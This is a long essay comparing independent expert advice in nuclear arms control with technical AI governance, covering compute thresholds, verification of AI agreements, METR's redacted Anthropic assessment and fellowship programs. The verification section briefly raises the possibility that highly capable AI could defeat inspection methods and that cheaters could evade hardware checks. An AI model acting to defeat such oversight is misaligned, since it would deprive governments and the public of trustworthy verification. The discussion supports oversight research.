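Sidney Drell of Stanford is a common example of the neutral adviser. Raymond Jeanloz, a Berkeley professor whom Drell mentored, told Princeton Alumni Weekly that people across the political spectrum respected Drell as an "honest broker." Drell also took positions of his own. He criticized President Reagan's missile shield, and later worked for a world without nuclear weapons alongside George Shultz, Reagan's former secretary of state. Jeanloz was a friend speaking in a memorial article, so Shultz's willingness to work with a critic of Reagan's program is better evidence of Drell's reputation. People seem to have trusted Drell because he reported technical facts accurately to those who disagreed with him.

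The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large general scientific society, used money from the MacArthur Foundation to open a center in Washington to serve as a "politically-neutral" channel between university experts and policymakers. The center's task force on the proposed Reliable Replacement Warhead included several university experts, and members of Congress cited its report when they decided on the warhead program's future. In its 2007 review, the MacArthur Foundation found that the center was better at bringing science to policymakers than at telling scientists what policymakers needed to know.

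The reviewers thought the center could be most useful early in a debate and to politically moderate policymakers. They expected AAAS's need to stay neutral to limit its role in some controversies that academics wanted to join. They also concluded that influence depends on personal trust between an expert and a decision-maker, which an intermediary can start but not maintain. Well-known researchers already had such contacts and did not need the center. When Princeton's physicists fought the Bush administration's reprocessing plan, they worked with advocacy groups instead.

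### The citizen-scientist

Frank von Hippel and Zia Mian of Princeton state their goal openly in the title of their account of the university's teaching, *Training Scientists for the Long, Global Struggle Against Nuclear Weapons*. They think a physicist who understands the danger should tell the public and try to change policy. Readers don't have to trust the physicist's motives, because they can redo the calculations from public data.

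Von Hippel found models for this role among older government advisers. In *In Memoriam*, Richard Garwin and von Hippel called Hans Bethe "a citizen-advocate seeking to stem the arms race." Von Hippel later praised Garwin for telling the government about a technology's costs and benefits as well as how to build it. Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* reports that this brought Garwin into conflict with President Nixon, whose missile defense and supersonic airliner he publicly opposed. Nixon later disbanded the science advisory committee on which Garwin had served, so scientists who criticized policy in public could lose their access to the White House.

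Groups that openly advocated policies still relied on insiders. Garwin, who had seen the relevant secret data, wrote several studies with the Union of Concerned Scientists, whose analysts worked from public information. In the group's *Memories of Dick Garwin*, a former co-author recalls that Garwin's name protected them from the charge that their physics was irrelevant because they had not seen that data. Anyone could check the group's calculations, but it still helped to have someone with a security clearance vouch for them.

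With public data, readers can catch bias in an article's numbers by recalculating them, but they may not notice what the author left out. A letter to Physics Today accused von Hippel of describing the dispute over the American Pershing II missile without mentioning the Soviet SS-20 missiles that had prompted it. It also complained that he gave the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations no credit for ending the arms race. In 2026 the magazine published three physicists' firsthand account of disarmament work in the 1980s and 1990s, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. Participants know things that other historians don't, but they are likely to remember their own part best.

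### Wilson's argument in *Strange Stability*

Wilson (2025), in *Strange Stability*, argues that the leading arms control advisers of the 1950s and 1960s, whom he calls "R&D elites," did more to support weapons research than to restrain it. According to Publishers Weekly's *Strange Stability* (2025), they advised the government and warned the public while developing weapons for private companies and federally funded projects, which gave them a financial incentive to keep the arms race going. Bethe, for example, consulted for Avco, which built reentry vehicles for American missiles.

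Wilson's case depends on how these advisers used the idea of strategic stability. Wilson found that strategists were talking about protecting missiles before they talked about stability. In the usual history, the idea of stability came first, when strategists worked out that neither side would strike first if both could retaliate, and therefore recommended putting missiles in hardened silos and submarines. In an excerpt from the book, Wilson describes stability as a metaphor from fields unrelated to strategy. According to the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, these included economics and cybernetics, the study of control systems. The word had no fixed meaning in strategy, so advisers could use it to defend policies they preferred for other reasons.

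The early arms control experts always preferred more research to make better weapons, Wilson told the Harvard Gazette in *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were*. He calls this "development without deployment." An adviser could say that deploying a missile defense would be destabilizing and still recommend more research on it. Laboratories and contractors would be paid for the research even if nobody built the system.

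The advisers also used stability to argue against disarmament. They said governments could not verify disarmament or erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb. In a disarmed world, they argued, the first country to rearm would have a large advantage, so each would be tempted to rearm first. Wilson points out that this conclusion was convenient for the organizations the advisers represented.

Wilson's history gives readers a reason to examine the stability argument more carefully, but the argument could be both convenient and correct. A race to rearm is a real danger, though the Princeton group's proposal to eliminate fissile material as well as warheads would give other countries more time to react to a cheater. Wilson also told the newspaper that the scientists sometimes served the weapons establishment without realizing it, which is a weaker charge than deliberate deception.

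Early reactions from outside the field were favorable. Publishers Weekly called the book "a sharp puncturing of Cold War mythology." In an endorsement for the publisher, Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, praised it as perhaps the first truly historical account of liberal defense scientists' role in the arms race, though publishers choose endorsements to sell books. Michael Axel, a naval officer, reviewed it for the US Naval Institute. Matias (2026) writes in *Strange Stability*, an essay about the book, that Axel argued physicists had unusual influence because nuclear weapons are so rarely used that officials have to rely on experts' speculation. If he is right, experts' independence matters more in this field than in most, because events rarely prove them wrong.

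### Bethe and Garwin's 1968 article

The sharpest dispute concerns the 1968 *Scientific American* article in which Bethe and Garwin criticized Sentinel, President Johnson's planned missile defense. According to Wilson, as retold by Matias, the two men submitted a draft supporting the system, and the magazine's editors pushed them into opposing it. Later scientists took Bethe and Garwin as models without knowing that both had contracts with weapons makers.

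Wilson repeated the charge on January 5, 2026, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which Manhattan Project scientists founded. The Bulletin's *Hans Bethe* page lists four replies. Von Hippel, who had worked with both physicists, defended their integrity. Garwin's son Tom called the article "false and incoherent." The other two replies were by Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford's center, and Barton Bernstein, a historian of nuclear weapons.

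Bernstein (2026) examined Wilson's documents in *Responsibility in scholarship*. In a 1960 passage about an earlier missile defense, the president's science committee wrote that there "may be valid arguments," but Wilson reported that there were "valid arguments." Wilson also quoted a 1965 advisory report that favored continued research, but left out its warning that deploying a missile defense might be a long-term disadvantage to the United States. The first is a small but real misquotation. The omission matters less to Wilson's broader argument, because an adviser who doubted deployment and recommended more research would fit "development without deployment" very well.

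Bernstein's best evidence is a letter that Garwin sent to every senator in July 1969. In it, Garwin attacked Safeguard, Nixon's replacement for Sentinel, and wrote, "I have contributed to the development of the concepts used in Safeguard." He therefore disclosed his work on missile defense to the people who would vote on it. Bernstein also doubts that Garwin, who worked for IBM, consulted for any outside defense contractor after about 1952. If he did not, the claim that he was profiting from weapons contracts in 1968 fails unless it refers to his work for IBM. Garwin later spoke freely about the weapons work he and Bethe had done, as in *The Secret Hans* (Garwin 2006), but he gave that talk decades after the article, and it described work at Los Alamos, not for companies.

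Bernstein objects to Wilson's assumption that Bethe's financial ties to defense contractors shaped his views, but he does not deny that the ties existed. Wilson admitted that it was hard to say why the two men accepted the editors' changes. Bernstein rightly calls it a leap for Wilson to then suggest that they "seem to have calculated" that they could oppose the Pentagon in public and remain insiders.

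Bernstein's reading of the article partly supports Wilson. The magazine advertised that countermeasures could "nullify" any missile defense yet imagined, but Bethe and Garwin wrote only that countermeasures could reduce its effectiveness. Bernstein thinks this wording left them room to support a light system, perhaps to defend missile sites. If so, the public message was stronger than their own views, as Wilson says. Other historians need Bethe's letters and drafts to find out whether the first draft really favored Sentinel. The government has closed Bethe's papers for national security reasons, so Bernstein asked Wilson to put his copies online.

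The evidence supports Wilson's claim that Bethe and Garwin helped develop missile defenses while opposing their deployment, but it does not yet support his claims about their motives. The letter to the senators is evidence against the charge that Garwin hid his role.

### From the advisers to the centers

Wilson's earlier work connects these advisers to the centers. In his doctoral dissertation, *Insiders and outsiders*, Wilson (2014) traced how arms control experts drew on foundation money to create the university programs. He described the experts as both insiders and outsiders, a milder judgment than the book's. Wilson himself held a fellowship at one of the centers, Stanford's, according to Harvard University's *Benjamin Wilson*.

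Several founders, including Paul Doty, Franklin Long, Drell and Jack Ruina, came from the advisory system he criticizes, and some of them kept its habits. The Stanford study of Reagan's missile shield, which Drell co-wrote, judged the program by its effect on strategic stability and recommended development without deployment, with research continuing at about the same cost as before. This recommendation did not threaten any laboratory's budget, but it may still have been sensible, since a research program can guard against a surprise by the other side.

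The financial part of Wilson's case applies less easily to the centers, which relied mainly on the Ford, Carnegie and MacArthur foundations, none of which sold weapons. Princeton's researchers wanted to ban the production of nuclear weapons materials, which would have closed plants and shrunk the weapons business. Theodore Postol of MIT attacked the claims of Raytheon, a donor to his university. Some center members may have had private consulting contracts, as the older advisers did, but nobody appears to have published a list of them. A historian could test Wilson's argument on the later generation by comparing members' contracts with their recommendations.

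### What the funders wanted

Foundations sold no weapons, but they too had preferences about what researchers studied. In 2015 Judith Reppy of Cornell and her colleague Catherine Kelleher asked MacArthur to support a project on eliminating nuclear weapons, which Carnegie had helped start. By their account, MacArthur's staff told them to change the subject to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers." In 2022 the foundation created a research network to rethink nuclear deterrence and gave the money to Harvard's Managing the Atom, which it had already supported for years.

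Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas studied such effects more broadly in *No Such Thing as a Free Donation?* (2022). They examined the funding of 45 leading foreign policy think tanks and interviewed nuclear policy analysts and grant managers. Money from organizations with a stake in nuclear weapons, such as arms manufacturers and the governments of nuclear-armed states, was common. The interviews suggested that this money limited what analysts felt free to write. Some censored themselves, and institutions filtered out unwelcome perspectives through their choice of people and projects.

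Funders can bias a field through their choice of whom to support, even if no analyst changes a conclusion for money. Suppose ten analysts favor keeping nuclear weapons and ten favor abolishing them, and funders support eight from the first group and two from the second. All ten funded analysts may be sincere, but officials who consult them will hear one view four times as often as the other.

Interviews can help explain how this pressure works, but they can't show how often it changed a published finding. Pelopidas runs a research program in Paris that refuses money from such stakeholders, so he also has an interest in the result. The survey covered think tanks, many of which have no endowment or tenured staff. The university centers had more protection, although their researchers on soft money were in much the same position as think tank analysts.

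Money from the Charles Koch Foundation divided the centers more openly than any other funding. The Koch brothers' opposition to foreign wars made them allies of scholars such as Harvard's Stephen Walt, who favor a more restrained foreign policy. In 2017 Harvard and MIT accepted a $3.7 million grant. When asked whether he had moral qualms, Steven Miller of Harvard's center said that if Harvard's scholars refused the money, it would go to others who might be less competent or less scrupulous.

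The foundation also approached Sarah Kreps, a Cornell political scientist whose work on the cost of American wars it admired. She offered to seek a grant for the university's peace studies institute. Reppy, for whom the institute is named, strongly objected, and the institute's steering committee agreed with her. Members worried about the foundation's reputation for attaching political conditions to its gifts. Some had heard that its representatives sat in on seminars it paid for, though others thought the representatives might learn something from attending.

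Long, the institute's founder, had been willing to take money from fortunes that had harmed society or the environment, but only after the people who made them had died. Charles and David Koch were still alive, and their companies were still in the oil business. Long's rule keeps a living donor from buying a better reputation or protecting a current business. But it would not have prevented the MacArthur Foundation's request to change the subject of Reppy and Kelleher's project, since John D. MacArthur had died in 1978. The weakness of Miller's argument is that it would justify taking money from almost anyone.

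Neither side appears to have shown that Koch money changed a scholar's conclusions. The Koch foundation seems mostly to have chosen scholars who already agreed with it. Disclosure helps readers allow for this, but not every funder wants it. The conservative Smith Richardson Foundation paid for a Cornell political scientist's book on Russia's wars in Chechnya and asked the author not to acknowledge the support.

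### The Cornell study of the air war

The first research project at Cornell's Peace Studies Program suggests that advocacy need not spoil analysis. In the early 1970s, when the program was new, physicists and political scientists who opposed the Vietnam War studied the American bombing of Indochina using only public sources. They estimated civilian casualties and, unlike most studies of bombing at the time, also examined the long-term damage to the environment. A commercial publisher brought out the book in 1972, while the bombing was still going on.

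The book gained a reputation as the most detailed and objective study of the campaign, and American military academies still assigned it in the 21st century. They had little reason to keep using antiwar propaganda for more than 30 years, though this does not prove that every estimate was right, since an instructor can assign a book to criticize it. The authors probably chose the subject because they opposed the war, but they used public sources, so people who disagreed with them could check their findings.

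### The pledge against missile shield research

In the 1980s, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois organized a national boycott of research on Reagan's missile shield. They objected to the program on technical grounds and also saw it as an obstacle to reducing nuclear arsenals. By 1987, more than half of the physicists at the 20 leading American physics departments and a majority of the faculty in 120 other physics and engineering departments had pledged not to work on it.

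The signatures showed what physicists thought of the program, but they were weak evidence about whether it would work, because most of the signers had probably never analyzed a missile defense. Physicists who joined the boycott also gave up the chance to learn from the research that they were wrong. If every skeptic had stayed away, the program would have been left to scientists who believed in it or needed the money.

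The American Physical Society's 1987 study of beam weapons, whose authors had seen the classified data, was a better test of the signers' technical judgment. It supported their doubts about early deployment but not the stronger claim that the shield was impossible.

People who took a public stand could still do careful work later. Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright, who left physics at Cornell during the boycott, helped write the 2000 study of decoys.

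### Postol and the Syrian chemical attacks

Postol's work on Syria is the strongest challenge to the view that independent critics are reliable. In August 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The American government blamed Syria's government. Postol and Richard Lloyd, a former weapons inspector, calculated from the rockets' size and shape that they could fly only about two kilometers. They concluded that the rockets could not have come from the center of the government-held area shown on a White House map.

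As in the Patriot dispute, Postol tested an official claim against public images. The estimate of a short range held up fairly well, but it showed only that the map was a poor guide to the launch site. It did not show that the rebels had fired the rockets, because government forces also held positions closer to the targets.

On April 4, 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Sheikhoun. The White House said a Syrian aircraft had dropped it, which Postol disputed. In October, a joint investigation by the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found the Syrian government responsible. Postol and several co-authors then used computer simulations to argue that an artillery rocket, not a bomb from an aircraft, had made the crater where investigators found sarin.

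*Science & Global Security*, the journal that Princeton's program edits, accepted the paper in 2019. Before it appeared, the investigative group Bellingcat published a detailed criticism, arguing among other things that the authors had ignored evidence inconsistent with a rocket. The editors reviewed the paper again, found problems in how the journal had handled peer review and revision, and decided not to publish it.

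Problems with peer review do not by themselves prove that the simulation was wrong. The larger weakness was that a crater's shape is only one piece of evidence. The investigators also had chemical samples, witness accounts and flight records, and an explanation of the crater has to fit those too.

Postol may have relied too much on the assumption that official technical claims are often false, which had served him well with Patriot. He was not campaigning for disarmament in this case, and no contractor was paying him to defend Syria. Neutrality toward the two political parties would not have kept him from relying too much on that assumption. Outside critics raised concerns only after the paper had passed peer review at a journal that had published his work for decades.

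## Technical AI governance: the research closest to the centers' work

Researchers who check claims about AI often have the same problem Theodore Postol had with Patriot, because whoever makes the claim also holds the best evidence. Part of the field of technical AI governance deals with this problem. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines the field as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. It defines governance as the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. The paper's 33 authors came from universities, companies and policy institutes, and included Mykel Kochenderfer, the incoming co-director of Stanford's center.

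The definition leaves out most work on making AI systems themselves safer, so it would normally exclude a method for training a model to be more honest. It would include a method for letting an inspector check a company's claims about the model.

### The field's main tasks

Assessment means finding out what an AI system can do and what harm it might cause. Access means letting outsiders study a model, its training data or records of its use without exposing private information. Verification means checking claims, such as a company's statement about where its chips are or what data it used. Security means protecting models from theft and chips from tampering. It overlaps with enforcement, because the same hardware protections could block uses of chips that the rules forbid. Reuel and colleagues added two more tasks: turning laws and principles into technical requirements, and watching the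 industry for new risks.

They listed unsolved problems under every heading. For example, policymakers had taken up the idea of watermarks, which are hidden signals that identify AI-generated content. Nobody knew whether the existing methods worked well enough for their purposes or would keep working as AI improved.

Governments have begun to act before researchers have solved these problems. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most advanced ("frontier") AI models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would set up a federal regulator to evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones. It also reports that the White House's SI Force has given developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external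 safety auditors. Those auditors will need reliable tests and ways to check what companies tell them, both of which were on the 2024 list of unsolved problems.

### Counting the operations in a training run

Some AI laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models need extra scrutiny. The estimate works much like the one for plutonium from a reactor's heat:

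training compute ≈ chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of the chips' top speed that the training run achieves. It is well below 100 percent because chips lose time waiting for data from one another. Suppose a company runs 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, for 90 days at 40 percent utilization. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the total is about 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

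The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can contest this presumption by showing that the model's capabilities don't justify it, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The run in the example would cross the threshold after about two weeks and end at six times the threshold. The developer would then have two weeks to notify the Commission's AI Office, according to Mondaq's *European Commission issues guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

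An outsider could badly misjudge this run's utilization and still classify the run correctly, because the total would fall below the threshold only if utilization were under about 6 percent. A smaller run is harder to classify. If the same chips trained a model for only 16 days, the total would be just over the threshold at 40 percent utilization and just under it at 35 percent.

Chip makers publish their products' speeds, but a chip works faster with less precise numbers, and an outsider may not know which precision the AI company used. The number of chips is harder to find, though sales figures, satellite images of data centers and the size of their power supply all help. The company usually knows the utilization and the length of the run, but outsiders have to guess them, as analysts once guessed how hard the Soviet Union ran its reactors. Even a good measurement of a data center's power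 use would leave it unclear whether the chips were training a new model or answering users' questions. Reuel and colleagues listed telling these workloads apart as an open problem.

An auditor can also estimate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) processed. A model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training data would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the same as the run in the example. If the two methods disagreed, the auditor would know that at least one input was wrong. The Commission accepts either method from developers. *Training compute thresholds*, a study for the EU, discusses how much harder the estimate becomes for complex model designs and why the methods need a common standard.

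PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that developers must count later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data toward the legal total, along with the main training run. An outsider who measured the main run perfectly could therefore still get the total wrong.

A fixed number of operations is also a less stable measure of danger than a fixed quantity of plutonium. Eight kilograms of plutonium is as useful for a bomb now as it was in 1985, but developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of compute, and they also use far more compute. After Anthropic's chief executive called for federal AI legislation, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ operations could burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs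 AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that Sacks put the leading models at roughly 10²⁷, a hundred times the proposed threshold. The 20,000 chips in the example would need about four years to reach 10²⁷. The calculation can identify the companies above a threshold, but the choice of threshold depends on which companies a government wants to regulate.

### Verifying an agreement on AI

Governments that agreed to limit AI would have to check each other's compliance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, examines how they might do this for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country had described its declared projects accurately and had no undeclared ones, in either known or hidden data centers.

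Baker and colleagues proposed six largely independent layers of verification. Three use hardware: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. If one layer failed, another might still detect a violation.

The sensors would help inspectors account for the work the chips had done. Inspectors would rerun parts of a declared training run on computers that both sides trusted and check whether the results matched. They would then add up all the declared work and compare it with the total that the power readings implied. If the readings implied more, the chips had done work the country had not declared.

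With this method, as with plutonium accounting, a small percentage error in a large total can hide a violation. In the 90-day example, a 16 percent error would be enough to hide a whole training run at the EU's threshold. A larger data center would need more accurate readings.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible way around every obstacle they identified, but much of the equipment does not exist yet, and nobody has tested the designs against a determined cheater. A country might, for instance, write code and data that pass the rerun test while hiding what the chips did. The team expected cheaters to be able to get around the hardware layers until researchers made substantial progress. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start sooner, but how well they worked would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

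*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is organized around what a government might want to know: where AI chips are, whether known chips are being kept out of large training runs, and whether the results of a model's safety tests are authentic. Locating a chip requires much less information than finding out what it is computing, so an agreement to register chips would probably be easier to verify than a limit on training. The study also examines whether highly capable AI could defeat the verification methods. This problem has no close equivalent in nuclear arms control, because plutonium can't be used to work out how to evade inspections.

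Verification inside one country has already started in California, where a 2025 law known as SB 53 leaves companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies check the companies' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how the state is carrying this out. Its 13 authors include Tino Cuéllar, who also co-chairs the nuclear proliferation task force that Harvard's center helped start. The paper describes a dilemma over evidence: AI changes so fast that an early rule may lock in a bad policy, while a late one may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. It could also test verification methods under easier conditions than a treaty would, because a state can penalize a company under its own laws.

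### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Outsiders could barely see this effect. If AI helps build its successors, new capabilities could arrive faster than regulators can test for them.

The result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to it from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

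METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main published evidence was a score combining many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026.

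Most of METR's other evidence is secret. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's training methods were improving. METR could say where a removal mattered to its conclusions but not what Anthropic had removed. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable.

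Access still let METR find something the public could not have found. In a risk report published in August, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in that version was just under 2, and that Anthropic had added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

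METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models for the project. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions, the same risk the government's science advisers had faced.

### Company secrets and state secrets

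Much like physicists with security clearances, METR's staff had to ask readers to trust their judgment. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes the organization's own version of a classification system, which has six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

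Companies, like governments, can have good reasons for secrecy. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could speed up other AI developers. If faster progress is the danger, publishing that information could make it worse, much as publishing a weapon design would. But the information is also commercially valuable, so an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic removed a passage to protect the public or its business. A reviewer with no stake in the company could decide more credibly what to redact.

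Legislators have better access to state secrets. When Princeton's physicists and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed over spent-fuel pools, Congress could order a study that used classified information. But when a committee of the British House of Commons asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's report, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. White accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify and called this "a trade-off." Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that commercial sensitivity was a reason not to publish the report but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence, and gave the company until December 11 to provide it.

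Outside assessments of AI companies may also be harder to check later. The American government eventually declassified its plutonium figures, so people could check the outsiders' estimates. AI companies have no comparable obligation to release old research data, although its commercial value probably fades within a few years as competitors catch up. A rule requiring companies to publish such data after a delay would let people check METR's past judgments.

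Heavy redaction can be avoided. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR information about the risks from AI agents inside their companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Apart from exceptions noted in the report, they withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment was probably redacted more heavily because it covered how a company improves its models, a subject so close to the company's main trade secrets.

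Government evaluators have also had trouble getting access. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the safeguards worked.

### What open-weight models let outsiders test

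Some developers publish a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine how it behaves. Anyone with enough computing power can then run the model without the developer's permission. Outsiders can repeat a safety test as often as they like, examine the model's internal workings, and train it further to see whether its safeguards can be removed. They can also count its parameters, which leaves the amount of training data as the main unknown in the second method of estimating compute.

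This is the closest AI equivalent to open-source analysis of weapons programs. In some ways it is better, because researchers can experiment on some models directly, which Princeton's physicists could never do with a Soviet reactor. When OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss, METR reviewed the company's testing methodology, according to METR's list of publications. Researchers who disagreed with either organization could download the model and run their own tests.

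But weights don't show what data a developer used, how many chips it has or what it is working on next. METR could not have learned from any published model how quickly Anthropic's research was moving. Open weights are most useful to outsiders for assessing models, and much less useful for verifying an agreement about future training runs.

### Whether two specialists can divide the work

Much of technical AI governance does not require one person to be an expert in both technology and policy. Reuel and colleagues sorted their open problems for readers from seven backgrounds, including cryptography, hardware engineering and machine learning theory, but not policy. They attached a two-page brief for policymakers. An engineer can design a tamper-proof case for a chip without knowing diplomacy if someone else has decided what the case must withstand.

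Dividing the work is harder when neither specialist can answer a question alone. An engineer designing power sensors for a treaty has to know how accurate they must be. That depends on how large a hidden training run would have to be to matter, which depends in turn on what the resulting model could do and how a rival government would react. The required accuracy also depends on what is possible and what it would cost, which a diplomat is unlikely to know. Baker and colleagues wrote for both kinds of reader, but left others to work out whether a given technical rule would achieve its political purpose.

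Two specialists who talk to each other can settle such a question, as Sidney Drell and his co-authors did for Reagan's missile shield, but someone first has to notice that it needs settling. In METR's comparison of the two risk reports, the arithmetic behind 1.97 was probably simple. But a statistician might have dismissed the difference between 1.97 and 2 as noise, and a policy analyst might have accepted "not yet by a factor of 2" as a clear answer. It took some knowledge of both statistics and policy to see that the published wording could mislead readers about how close the company was to its own warning threshold.

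Hybrid experts therefore seem most useful for writing technical rules and interpreting ambiguous results, while specialists can do most of the building and testing in between. Nuclear work was easier for one person to cover. Frank von Hippel could estimate a plutonium stockpile, write the article and brief Congress himself. But verifying an AI agreement would require knowledge of chip design, cryptography and machine learning, and few people know all three, let alone policy as well.

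## Who trains people in both AI and policy

Since 2019, universities and nonprofits have started several programs for people who want to work on both AI and policy. The best-funded university center is probably Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It opened in 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. That is about twice Ford's entire 1973 appropriation for the nuclear centers, which was $4.5 million, or about $26 million in 2019 prices.

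### The university centers

Open Philanthropy later added $42 million, which raised CSET's total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million, according to CSET. The center grew to more than 50 full-time staff. Dewey Murdick, its director at the time, said the money let researchers pursue the most important topics without short-term deliverables. The grants were temporary, unlike Ford's endowment at Harvard. A $100 million endowment with a 5 percent annual payout would have given CSET $5 million a year indefinitely, about a third of its average annual funding over those seven years.

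CSET now has other donors. Its annual report, CSET (2026), lists 13 for 2025, including Google's charitable arm, which gave $1 million or more, and Apple and Nvidia, which gave much less. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is not on the list, perhaps because its payments came under the older agreements.

Some of CSET's work resembles the nuclear centers' open-source analysis. In 2025 its researchers used nearly 3,000 contract awards to study how China's military and commercial companies work together on AI. Most of the staff are analysts and research fellows, not professors. CSET has one director, Helen Toner, who took over on an interim basis in September 2025. Former staff have gone to the National Security Council, the White House science office, Congress and Stanford, but CSET does not say how many.

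The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative has something close to Stanford's two-director rule. The initiative says its leaders are Robert Trager, a social scientist specializing in international relations, and Michael Osborne, a machine learning specialist. In March 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.4 million over four years for a technical AI governance program there, according to Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* (2025). The grant pays for postgraduate students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting faculty, but not for a permanent professorship. In *Global Challenges, Groundbreaking Solutions*, the Oxford Martin School reports that people affiliated with the initiative hold senior roles at the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI institute, but again the report doesn't give the number of people.

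Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy depends more on the university's regular departments. According to the center, its professors hold posts in computer science, the policy school and other departments, and at least one assistant professor belongs to both computer science and the policy school. This suggests computer science departments accept research on technology policy more readily than physics departments accepted research on plutonium. A computer scientist who tests an AI system can publish the result as computer science.

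The Princeton center also takes visiting professors, postdoctoral researchers and recent graduates, whom it calls Emerging Scholars. One of its visiting professorships, which lasts up to nine months, is named after Microsoft. In 2026 the center added a group of experienced technologists who advise state and local governments, according to Princeton CITP's *Introducing the New CITP Non-Resident Technology Fellows 2026 Cohort* (2026).

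Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) can appoint professors, unlike the university's arms control center, which still has to make appointments through its parent institute. But HAI covers fields from robotics to education, so its professors will not necessarily work on security or governance.

### Fellowships that place people in government

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays AI and biotechnology experts to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. It has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to train and place another 35 in 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. The number planned for 2026 is more than twice the yearly average at Harvard's nuclear center in its early decades.

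Fellows take a part-time online course from January to March on how the federal government works, policy analysis and memo writing. They then spend about two months finding a host, usually start work in the summer and can stay for up to two years. The host directs their work, so they do what the office needs rather than their own research. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) lists a base salary of $130,000 for fellows and at least $190,000 for senior fellows. Applicants do not need a technical degree, and past fellows include historians and lawyers as well as engineers.

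TechCongress, an older and smaller program, places technologists only in Congress. Its 2026 group has 15 fellows. TechCongress describes the fellowship as "a master's in Congress" in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* (2026).

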